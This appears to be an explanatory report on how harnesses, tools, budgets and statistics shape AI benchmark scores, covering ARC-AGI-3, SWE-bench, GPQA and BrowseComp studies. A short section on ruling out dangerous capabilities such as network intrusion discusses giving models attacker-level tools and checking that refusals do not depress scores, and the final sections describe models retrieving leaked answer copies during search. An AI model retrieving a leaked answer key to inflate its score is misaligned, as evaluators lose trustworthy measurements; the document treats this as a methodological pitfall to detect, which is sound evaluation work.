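In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of this to the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

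OpenAI reran the benchmark's public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's private reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, summarizes old parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them as the official harness does. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI published scores only for the two settings together, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

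When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its choosing. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own settings, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on semi-private games, meaning games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

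| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

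These harnesses differ in how they handle memory and context (what the model can still see of its earlier work), not in browsing. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* keeps web search off, partly because a model that searched could leak the hidden games. It also keeps code execution off by default.

Retained memory made more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The small differences among the adapter scores probably mean little, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, and all twelve of these runs cost more. If the cap applied to some models and not others, their testing conditions would differ in that way too.

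Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its launch coverage did the same, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison. That is still a large improvement in two months.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness partly by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with this little help. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It also wants to measure only the model's intelligence, not the harness writer's. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

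That is a good reason to keep such harnesses out of the ranking, but OpenAI's two settings contain no knowledge of the games, and any developer can turn them on. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general-purpose settings that every customer can use.

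Using the same standard harness for every model does not by itself make a comparison fair, just as a printed test is unfair to a blind pupil even when every pupil gets the same one.

Using the same interface for every model can still put some at a disadvantage. If one company trains its models to rely on private reasoning and another trains them to write thorough notes, a harness that keeps only the notes hurts the first company's models more. DePascale and Gong's warning about unfamiliar tools applies here.

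One odd result in the table may be a sign of this. In the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, where the harness preserves it. This is only a guess, because each setting was run only once.

OpenAI mainly argues that evaluators should use the settings it deploys in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, because those best match real use. This is clearly right for claims about usefulness, but it holds less well for developers who still use OpenAI's older programming interface, which OpenAI advises them to stop using. OpenAI ran the July experiment on its own model, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect with Astra on hidden games, so there is little doubt that the effect is real.

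The weakness of OpenAI's position is that when each company uses its own settings, the scores compare whole products. Chollet calls this "a potential parity issue" that he can accept if the settings and cost are clear. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong. The Decoder compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure came from the public games, and ARC Prize uses the semi-private ones for its leaderboard.

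By December, which model came first depended on the harness. Faisal (2026) reports the standard scores below in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the adapter scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 in the adapter column is almost certainly an adapter score, since it is far above the model's standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
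| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 leads by 10.9 points in the standard harness but trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 2.3 points with adapters. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that they are of little use for ranking the models. The standard scores are much further apart, but some of that spread may reflect how well each company's models take notes. The standard scores suit claims about which model performs best with a bare interface. The adapter scores are better evidence on whether current AI can learn unfamiliar games of this kind at all, and they show that it can.

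### Ruling out a dangerous capability

A claim that a model can't do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended computer network, is harder to support than a claim that it can. One success under realistic conditions proves that the capability exists, whereas a failure may only mean that the evaluator chose a poor setup. Failing a no-tools test is especially weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because with tools it might look up technical details it can't recall and run code for long calculations it gets wrong.

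A low score can greatly understate what a model can do, as results on ARC-AGI-3 show. Two ordinary settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set, so its 7.8% in July could have misled someone into thinking it couldn't learn new games. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

Giving a model some tools also doesn't guarantee that its score will reflect everything it can do. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results on the public games for many harnesses. One that ARC Prize adapted from an agent called OpenClaw, with memory and code execution, scored 5.2% in May. In July, an outside developer's coding agent, which writes a working model of each game in Python and plans with it, scored 99.0% for about $400. The underlying models may differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the harness, but an evaluator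 who had tried only the first harness would have underestimated what was possible with code.

ARC Prize also built a "Human Intelligence Harness" that contained as much human know-how as possible and scored 95.3%. That score is poor evidence of a model's general intelligence. In a test of whether a model is dangerous, though, the same kind of help would be legitimate, because an attacker can also contribute expertise. Such a test should measure whether the attacker and the model can succeed together.

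An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability should give the model the best tools, budget and instructions that a plausible attacker could obtain, and check that refusals aren't lowering the score. Even then, the claim only covers attackers with similar resources. Better harnesses may appear later, so a developer may have to repeat the test even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### Comparing models with people

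A comparison with people depends on what they were allowed to use as well as who they were. *GPQA: A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark* (Rein et al., 2023) reports that experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field averaged 65% on its questions, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognized. Highly skilled people from outside the field averaged 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

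Suppose a model scores 50% on the same questions without tools. It has beaten skilled non-experts who had the whole web, which is stronger evidence of its ability than beating them on equal terms. A score of 30% would be ambiguous, because web access might explain why the people did better. If only the model had search, outscoring the people would be weak evidence that it is more capable than they are, but scoring lower would be strong evidence that it is less capable.

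These averages don't apply to GPQA Diamond, because the questions in that subset were chosen partly by how these same people had answered them. Reusing their answers would overstate the experts' accuracy and understate the non-experts', so a fair human baseline for Diamond requires testing new people.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed, which gave them some incentive to try. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it played more efficiently than the typical person who solved a level, but weaker evidence about intelligence in general, and ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI.

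The adapter may also match the human test more closely than the standard harness does. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, but a model in the standard harness forgets its reasoning after every move. The model can keep written notes there, which the people couldn't do because they had no scratch pad. Neither condition is an exact match, but forgetting one's reasoning seems a greater handicap than having no scratch pad.

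A code sandbox moves the test much further from human conditions. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run programs. For one maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, and then wrote another to predict the patrols' movements. The human participants had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize warns that PRO-LONG results reflect the model and its tools together, under conditions that don't match its human testing. A fair comparison would need people who can program, with the same sandbox and enough time to use it.

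## Running the same questions with and without tools

A model's tool gain may not come entirely from the tools, because turning them on changes other things too. The prompt includes instructions for using them, and the model may have to answer in a different format. It usually gets more turns and tokens, which give it more room to reason. It also has to decide whether to call a tool, and it receives new information only if it does. An evaluator who asks what web search adds probably wants to know the effect of that information, but the tool gain includes the effects of all these changes.

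*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) gives an example in which a correct answer depended on whether the model called a tool. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B was asked how many heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) a molecule has, and it could call a program that counts them. Under four wordings of the question, it called the program and answered correctly. Under a fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it started counting atoms in prose, ran out of tokens before calling the program, and answered incorrectly. With the program's output printed in the prompt, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

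### Matched conditions

To separate these changes, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran the same questions, in the same five wordings, under several conditions. The table lists the main ones, with the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on the four-option molecule questions.

| Condition | What happens | Phi-4, molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed readout | The model answers at once, on a line starting "ANSWER:" | 52% |
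| Reasoning | The model writes out its reasoning, then answers on that line | 57% |
| Supplied report | The tool's output is already in the prompt, and the model answers at once | 98% |
| Tool loop | The model may call tools by writing a line of text, and reads the output before answering | 75% |
| Constant tools | The loop is the same, but every tool replies "no information" | 51% |

Phi-4 scored 75% with tools and 57% with reasoning alone, so a plain on/off comparison would show a tool gain of 18 points. It scored only 51% with the useless tools, so the instructions and extra turns didn't help by themselves. With the output in its prompt, it scored 98%, 41 points more than with reasoning alone. The tool loop produced less than half of that improvement, mainly because Phi-4 called a tool in only about half of its attempts.

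The researchers also ran a native interface for three other models. It replaces the loop's lines of text with the tool-call format that the developer trained the model to produce. Comparing it with the loop shows how much of a result depends on how the evaluator connected the tools.

These conditions don't fully separate the causes of the tool gain. The supplied-report condition removes the decision to call a tool, but it also removes the reasoning before the answer. The constant-tool condition keeps the tool-calling loop and removes the information, but a model that repeatedly receives "no information" may behave differently from one whose tools work. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore treat the conditions as diagnostic comparisons.

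Their first formula expresses a model's accuracy under a wording *w* in terms of how often it calls a tool:

acc(w) = a₀(w) + c(w) × [a₁(w) − a₀(w)]

Here c(w) is the share of attempts with at least one tool call, a₁(w) is the accuracy of those attempts, and a₀(w) is the accuracy of the rest. On molecules, models that called a tool were right at least 97% of the time. If Phi-4 was right in 98% of attempts with a call and 52% of those without, calling a tool in half its attempts would give it 0.52 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 75%, which is what it scored. The difference between a₁ and a₀ isn't necessarily the effect of calling a tool, because the model may call tools more often on easier or harder questions.

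The second formula measures how much the comparison between two models, *a* and *b*, depends on the wording. For each wording, take the difference in accuracy:

D(w) = acc_a(w) − acc_b(w)

The wording spread of the pair is the largest of these differences minus the smallest:

S = max D(w) − min D(w)

In an invented example, two models with equal knowledge of chemistry are both right 98% of the time when they call a tool and 50% when they don't. Model A calls the tool in 90% of attempts under every wording, so it always scores about 93%. Model B calls it every time under one wording and in 60% of attempts under another, so it scores 98% and then 79%. Model A trails by 5 points under the first wording and leads by 14 under the second, so the change in wording shifts the gap between them by 19 points.

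### How the wording changed the comparison

The study's six main models were all open: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. It covered five domains, with 504 questions on molecules, 504 on graphs (networks of points joined by lines), 361 on musical scores, 500 on financial tables and 336 in mathematics. For molecules and graphs, one of the tools could answer each question outright. In music, the tools were sometimes wrong. In tables and mathematics, they returned rows, columns or the results of calculations, which the model had to combine.

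Tools often increased the wording spread, which is how much the gap between two models changes with the wording of the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had predicted that tools would halve the spread for every pair, which seems reasonable, since a program returns the same output however the evaluator phrases the question. On molecules, the median spread was 17 percentage points when the models had to fetch the information themselves through the tool loop, and 2 points when they were given the report.

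With tools, which model in a pair scored higher sometimes depended on the wording. In 4 of the 15 pairs on molecules, 4 on music and 2 in mathematics, each model led the other by more than five points under at least one wording. No pair reversed by that much without tools, whether or not the models reasoned first. A leaderboard that used a single wording would have ranked these pairs partly by how each model reacted to that wording.

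The most extreme case was an older and larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, which the researchers tested separately. It called a tool in at most 3% of attempts when the wording asked for only the letter of the correct option, compared with at least 61% under the other wordings. The model seems to have treated the request for a bare letter as an instruction to do nothing else first. When the researchers removed the formatting requests that differed between wordings, it called a tool every time.

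That fix didn't work for Qwen3-8B or Phi-4, which still called tools much more often under some wordings than others. Asking the model once to make a call before accepting its answer worked well for Qwen3-8B but not for Llama-3.1-8B. On molecules, the most successful changes were the native interface and a rewritten description of the tools. With the native interface, all three models tested called a tool every time, and none of their 12 comparisons had a detectably larger spread than under the fixed readout, compared with 10 of the 12 with the text loop.

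Tools lowered accuracy for most models in tables and mathematics, where they supplied only part of the answer.

| Model | Tables, reasoning | Tables, tools | Mathematics, reasoning | Mathematics, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 57% | 84% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 22% | 56% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71% | 61% | 85% | 86% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 74% | 46% | 77% | 68% |
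| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74% | 70% | 80% | 64% |

Part of the loss came from a text loop that suited these models badly, so the result does not show that a calculator makes a model worse at arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B used up its six permitted calls in 61% of its attempts at the table questions with the text loop, but in only 8% with the native interface. The native interface also raised Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on tables from 46% to 63%, still well below its score without tools.

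The models in the study had between 4 and 72 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models, and none was a recent frontier system. The researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and tested only English wordings. Five wordings are also a small sample. When three of the models took the molecule questions in ten wordings, the typical spread with tools nearly tripled. A frontier model trained to use tools probably calls them more consistently, and within the Qwen3 family the models from 14 billion parameters upward called tools under almost every wording. But size alone does not guarantee this, as Qwen2.5-72B shows. Evaluators can easily check by recording how often each model calls a tool under a few different wordings.

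### The cost of the interface

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar sequence of conditions to estimate how much tool calling itself lowers a model's performance, apart from any benefit the tool provides. The researchers gave models school mathematics problems, many with related but irrelevant text added, and offered them a calculator.

| Condition | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-32B |
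|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no tools | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Tool-calling format, but no tools | 86.8% | 78.6% |
| Tools that return nothing useful | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Working calculator | 76.6% | 75.8% |

The format lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 4 points, the useless tools lowered it by another 38, and making the calculator work raised it by 28, for a net loss of 14 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss a "tool-use tax". They emphasize the distracting text, but the loss was just as large on the problems without it, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with reasoning alone and 75.4% with the calculator.

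The 38-point drop probably overstates the harm that the calling procedure does to a model whose tools work, because a broken calculator can do harm of its own. In the study by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, four models kept calling the empty tools until they reached the limit in 17% to 68% of their attempts at table questions. Any overestimate of the procedure's harm also inflates the estimated benefit of the working tool, since the two must add up to the same net change. The net loss of 14 points is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the dummy tool behaves.

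The problems were also easy for models that could already do the arithmetic, so the calculator could not help much. Every model in the earlier table of Humanity's Last Exam scores gained from tools. But the experiment shows that a useful tool can produce a small or negative gain if its interface is awkward.

A test without any tool calls shows most clearly how much an interface can matter. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested how well models write instructions for particle physics software. They ran 42 model deployments (a deployment is a model served in a particular way) on five requests, each in two versions with the same physics. In one version, the model wrote commands in the software's own language. In the other, it filled in named fields, such as the beam energy and number of collisions, and an ordinary program turned them into commands.

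The models passed 21 of 210 attempts with the command language and 159 with named fields. All but one of the 42 deployments had a higher average score with named fields. Almost all the failures in the command language involved a formatting or syntax error. Someone who saw only the command-language scores could easily have concluded that the models didn't understand the physics.

The scoring rules exaggerated the difference. The scorer rejected commands wrapped in code-formatting markers but removed the same markers from named-field answers. Singh and Vempati rescored the 17 deployments for which they had suitable records. When they removed the markers from both versions, 11 of 85 commands passed, compared with 72 of 85 named-field answers. When they rejected answers with markers in both versions, the counts fell to 2 and 20. The effect is clearly real, but a list of named fields also reminds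 the model what to include, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding the command syntax.

An evaluator comparing a model with and without tools should use the same answer format and grading rules in both conditions. Harnesses often make this hard, because a model with tools may submit a file while a model without them writes its answer in a chat.

### Harnesses on coding tests

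SWE-bench Verified is a coding test on which every model has tools. In each of its 500 tasks, a model has to fix a problem in a real Python project, and automated tests check the fix. According to the research group Epoch AI, changing the harness moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the harness the setup choice that most affects the score on such a test.

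Those are the largest differences found, and a single comparison can show a large difference by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most studies of harnesses don't report results from rerunning the same model on the same test in the same harness. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

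On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the test also altered 13%, and changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, run with four of the models, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between harnesses.

The exceptions were large, though. On the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. On the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. These gaps are about as big as those Epoch AI found, so the two sets of findings don't seem to conflict. The harness usually makes little difference to how many of these tasks a model solves, but one that suits the model badly can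 lower its score a lot. Epoch AI also says that harnesses matter more for weaker models, which may explain why the older models it tested were more sensitive to the choice of harness.

SWE-bench Verified has become a poor test of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions have leaked into training data. This could make harnesses look less important than they are, since a model that remembers a fix needs less help finding it. But there is similar evidence from a cleaned-up successor. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the harness affected the cost of running open-weight models more than their accuracy.

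For comparisons with and without tools, the most useful part of Liu and Han's study is the rerun. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of the same level. In the second, two of the harnesses differed by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but the difference was no longer significant when Liu and Han combined the runs. A 3-point gain from tools is just as doubtful if it comes from one run in each condition. Running the no-tools condition twice shows how much the score varies between identical runs.

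### Equal tokens, time or money

A model with tools usually does more work per question, so a higher score might come from the extra work rather than the tools. The model might have done as well without tools if it had been allowed to think for longer. Evaluators can give both conditions the same budget, but they have to decide what counts toward it.

Counting tokens is best for finding out whether the tool itself helps. The evaluator can give the no-tools model as many tokens as the with-tools model used and see how much of the gain remains. Deciding which tokens to count is difficult, because a browsing model reads long web pages it didn't write and usually rereads its whole history at every step. Most providers keep this repeated text in a cache and charge much less for it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes separate limits of 2 million ordinary tokens and 20 million cached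 ones. Models rarely reach these limits, so the limits guard against runaway costs without much affecting the scores.

Some benchmarks measure a model's budget in different units with and without tools. *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests how models divide a shared budget among several problems, counts output tokens when models have no tools and tool actions when they do. Each unit makes sense alone, but there is no way to convert tokens of reasoning into program runs, so the two budgets can't be called equal.

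Comparing agents at equal numbers of steps can be just as misleading. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares a plain web agent with agents that also store and reuse what they learned on earlier tasks. One of these agents, AWM, used more tokens in 10 steps than the plain agent did in 15, partly because the stored material made every prompt longer. A comparison at 10 steps each would have given AWM a much bigger token budget.

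Response time matters to users, but it depends heavily on the equipment. In Liu and Han's experiment, when the models ran on their own machines, Claude Code took about twice as long per step as the other harnesses because of how it used the cache, so they doubled its overall time limit. With equal limits, a quirk of their server could have been mistaken for a weakness in the harness.

Money is the right measure for a buyer, and it puts all kinds of tokens on one scale. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave many models the same harness, with code and image tools, for a test on scientific images. Its *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports costs from $0.02 to $1.77 per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored almost the same, 60% and 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls. A budget that suited one of them would have been too large or too small for the other.

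Prices also change, and they differ between companies for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. In Liu and Han's data, the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charged about 29% of the normal input price for cached text, while DeepSeek charged about 3%. An evaluator who matches costs should also publish the token counts so readers can redo the calculation at later prices.

Tools can reduce the amount of work a model does. In *TIDE-Bench* (2026), models given Python sometimes used fewer tokens on mathematics problems because a short program replaced a long written calculation. Their scores barely improved, so accuracy alone would not have shown the main benefit.

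Testing at a single tool budget, even a carefully matched one, doesn't show how much a model's score depends on the budget. On *MathConstraint* (2026), a set of 329 combinatorial problems, GPT-5.5 scored 19.5% with a budget of one tool call, 41.0% with two, 63.2% with four and 80.9% with eight. The three lower scores are conservative because they come from replaying the full runs with smaller limits. A model that knew it had only one call might have used it better.

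The curve's shape also depends on the model. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, raising the reasoning setting from low to high took Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.3% to 55.9%. The same change took GPT-5.4 only from 57.8% to 60.2%, though it more than doubled the text the model produced. GPT-5.4's lead therefore shrank from 25.5 points to 4.3. It is better to run both conditions at two or three budgets where possible. An evaluator who can test only one budget should give both conditions the same number of tokens for a claim about what the tool adds, and the same money or time for a claim about which product to use.

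### Counting question by question

Once the conditions match, the best way to analyze the results is to compare each model's two answers to each question. For example, models A and B might each answer the same 1,000 questions once without tools and once with them. A question is "gained" if the model got it right only with tools, and "lost" if only without them.

| | Right in both | Gained | Lost | Wrong in both | Score, no tools | Score, with tools |
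|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Model B | 400 | 220 | 50 | 330 | 45.0% | 62.0% |

Tools raise model A's score by 10 points and model B's by 17. A leads by 5 points without tools, but B leads by 2 with them.

The standard error of a tool gain indicates how much it would vary with a different sample of similar questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the paired differences, one for each question. Here each difference is 1 for a gained question, −1 for a lost one and 0 for the rest. With *g* questions gained and *l* lost out of *n*, this comes to

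SE = √{[(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²] / n}

For model A, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.20 − 0.01)/1,000] = 0.0138, or 1.4 points. For model B, it is √[(0.27 − 0.0289)/1,000] = 0.0155, or 1.6 points. Someone who had only model A's two total scores would have to treat them as if they came from separate sets of questions, which gives √[(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/1,000] = 0.0221, or 2.2 points. Pairing is more precise because a hard question tends to lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes this shared effect. Without pairing, the evaluator would need about two and a half times as many questions to get the same precision.

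Model B's gain is 7 points larger than model A's. If the two gains are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(1.38² + 1.55²), or about 2.1 points. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so tools almost certainly helped B more than A in this test.

That doesn't establish that B is the better model with tools, because its lead there is only 2 points. Even with pairing, a lead that small would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on about 100 questions or fewer, and models that score around 60% would probably disagree on more. There is strong evidence that tools closed the gap between the models, but only weak evidence that B has overtaken A, which is what a reader who saw only the rankings would probably conclude.

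The two gains also probably aren't independent, since both models answered the same questions. A page that helps A answer a question may well help B answer it too. Suppose 90 of the gained questions and 15 of the lost ones are the same for both models, and none is gained by one and lost by the other. Calculating B's change minus A's change for each question then gives a standard error of 1.6 points, down from 2.1. If tools tended to help the two models on different questions, the standard error could be larger than 2.1. We can't tell which is the case from the totals.

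With tools, model B correctly answered 40% of the questions it had got wrong without them, compared with 30% for model A, so its larger gain isn't due only to its lower starting score.

Individual gains and losses may be due to chance. In one of Liu and Han's comparisons, rerunning the same model in the same harness changed the outcome of 6% to 8% of tasks. At that rate, repeating model A's no-tools run would change the outcome on 60 to 80 of its 1,000 questions, perhaps half of them for the worse. Most of the 50 questions that A "lost" with tools could therefore be ordinary variation. The standard error already allows for this variation, but a list of questions that tools supposedly made harder could include many that changed by chance. Running each condition several times would show which losses recur.

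The evaluator can then sort the gained and lost questions by whether the model called a tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) does this for models that can crop and enlarge images. If the model gained a question without calling a tool, the gain must come from the changed instructions or from chance.

Even a gain that follows a tool call may not have required the call. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that write code to examine images. Of the questions the first agent solved with tools, 93% were also solved by at least one of two versions without tools. For the second agent, the figure was 96%. These percentages somewhat overstate performance without tools, because two versions have two chances to get each question right. The researchers also edited finished attempts, deleting the tool's output in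 some and the request for it in others. On photographs of real scenes, one agent, DeepEyesV2, departed less from its usual pattern of right and wrong answers when the output was deleted than when the request was. It seems to have learned the habit of calling a tool better than it learned to use the result.

When each pair of models is tested separately, comparing more models makes a false difference more likely. In a simulation of four equally good models in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), testing the six pairs separately produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. In real data from six similar models, 5 of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only 3 did after a standard correction. Mandujano Reyes recommends a single statistical model that estimates an effect for each AI model and accounts for the difficulty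 of each question. To measure tool gains, an evaluator can add an effect for having tools and another for how much that effect differs between models.

Such a model can also account for groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. These give less information than the same number of unrelated questions. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, ignoring the groups made the standard error of a score too small by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. Web search can create new groups, because one page may answer several questions that otherwise have little in common.

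## Checking where a correct answer came from

A browsing model gets the same score for a correct answer regardless of where the answer came from. The model may have been able to answer without searching. It may have worked the answer out from pages it found, which is what a search benchmark is supposed to measure. Or it may have found a copy of the test with the answers, which researchers call search-time contamination.

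Evaluators can estimate how much each source contributes by removing it. Running the test without tools shows what the model can answer on its own, withholding the supporting documents shows whether its answers depended on them, and blocking copies of the test shows how much those copies helped. Removing one thing tends to change others, though, which is a problem with any matched conditions.

### What the model already knew

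*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models can answer a good part of BrowseComp without search, although the benchmark is meant to require it. Six models took BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE, and GAIA, a general test of AI assistants, all without tools. A question counted as correct if at least one of four attempts was correct (pass@4). Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

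No-tools scores on BrowseComp ranged from 20.4%, for an earlier version of the DeepSeek model listed in the opening section's HLE table, to 44.5%, for the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5.

| Model | BrowseComp, no tools | Gain from tools | BrowseComp, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 28.5 | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 49.4 | 69.8% |

With tools, MiniMax's lead shrinks from 24 points to about 3 because DeepSeek's model gains far more from searching. Someone who saw only the last column would think the two models were about equally good at searching.

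The no-tools scores overstate how much a model remembered, though. A model had four attempts to guess correctly, and its instructions were to make its best guess when it was unsure. Some of the right answers probably came from reasoning about the clues, as Mythos Preview's sometimes did.

The no-tools test also differed slightly between the two models, because the researchers switched off DeepSeek's reasoning mode but not MiniMax's. DeepSeek's 20.4% may therefore understate what it could answer without search, and its 49.4-point gain may come partly from reasoning as well as from search.

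A model that can answer a question from memory may still find the answer by searching when it has tools. Memory can also help with questions the model can't answer without tools, because it can search for a name it half remembers. A high no-tools score is therefore a useful sign that a benchmark no longer isolates search, but it doesn't show exactly how many of the correct answers in the with-tools score were remembered and how many were found by searching.

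### Taking the evidence away

Researchers can't delete pages from the live web for an experiment, so they need a closed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The model searches its 100,195 web documents instead of the live web. For each question, people checked which documents support the answer. The collection also includes an average of about 76 "hard negatives" per question, documents that look relevant but don't help.

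*LiveBrowseComp* removed every supporting document from this collection and left the rest. The search tool still worked, but nothing it returned could confirm the right answer. The table gives pass@4 scores on the BrowseComp-Plus questions.

| Model | No tools | Search, supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
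| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did much worse with a useless search tool than with no tool at all. The researchers conclude that these models mainly use search to confirm answers guessed from memory. In their account, a model goes wrong when it finds no support for its guess.

The models' search logs offer some support for this. More than half of the queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved text. When a search did return a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. But good human researchers also search on hunches, and a model can have a hunch about which university to look up without remembering the answer.

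The drop in scores has at least two other explanations. One is that the hard negatives, which were still in the collection, could have distracted the models. A model that would have answered correctly from memory could have read several plausible pages about something else and given a different answer. A model that answered only from memory would have scored about 26% in both conditions, so these models clearly failed to give some correct answers that they could have produced.

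The other explanation is that models were more cautious when they could search. The no-tools instructions were to guess, while the standard search instructions were to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. A model that followed both sets would give more of its unconfirmed answers without tools. Withholding those answers after a search would serve many users well, since an answer that a long search can't support is often wrong.

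The removal test therefore shows that the models handle a failed search badly, or at least differently from having no search. It is weak evidence about how much of an ordinary BrowseComp score comes from memory, because it includes no runs with the supporting evidence in place.

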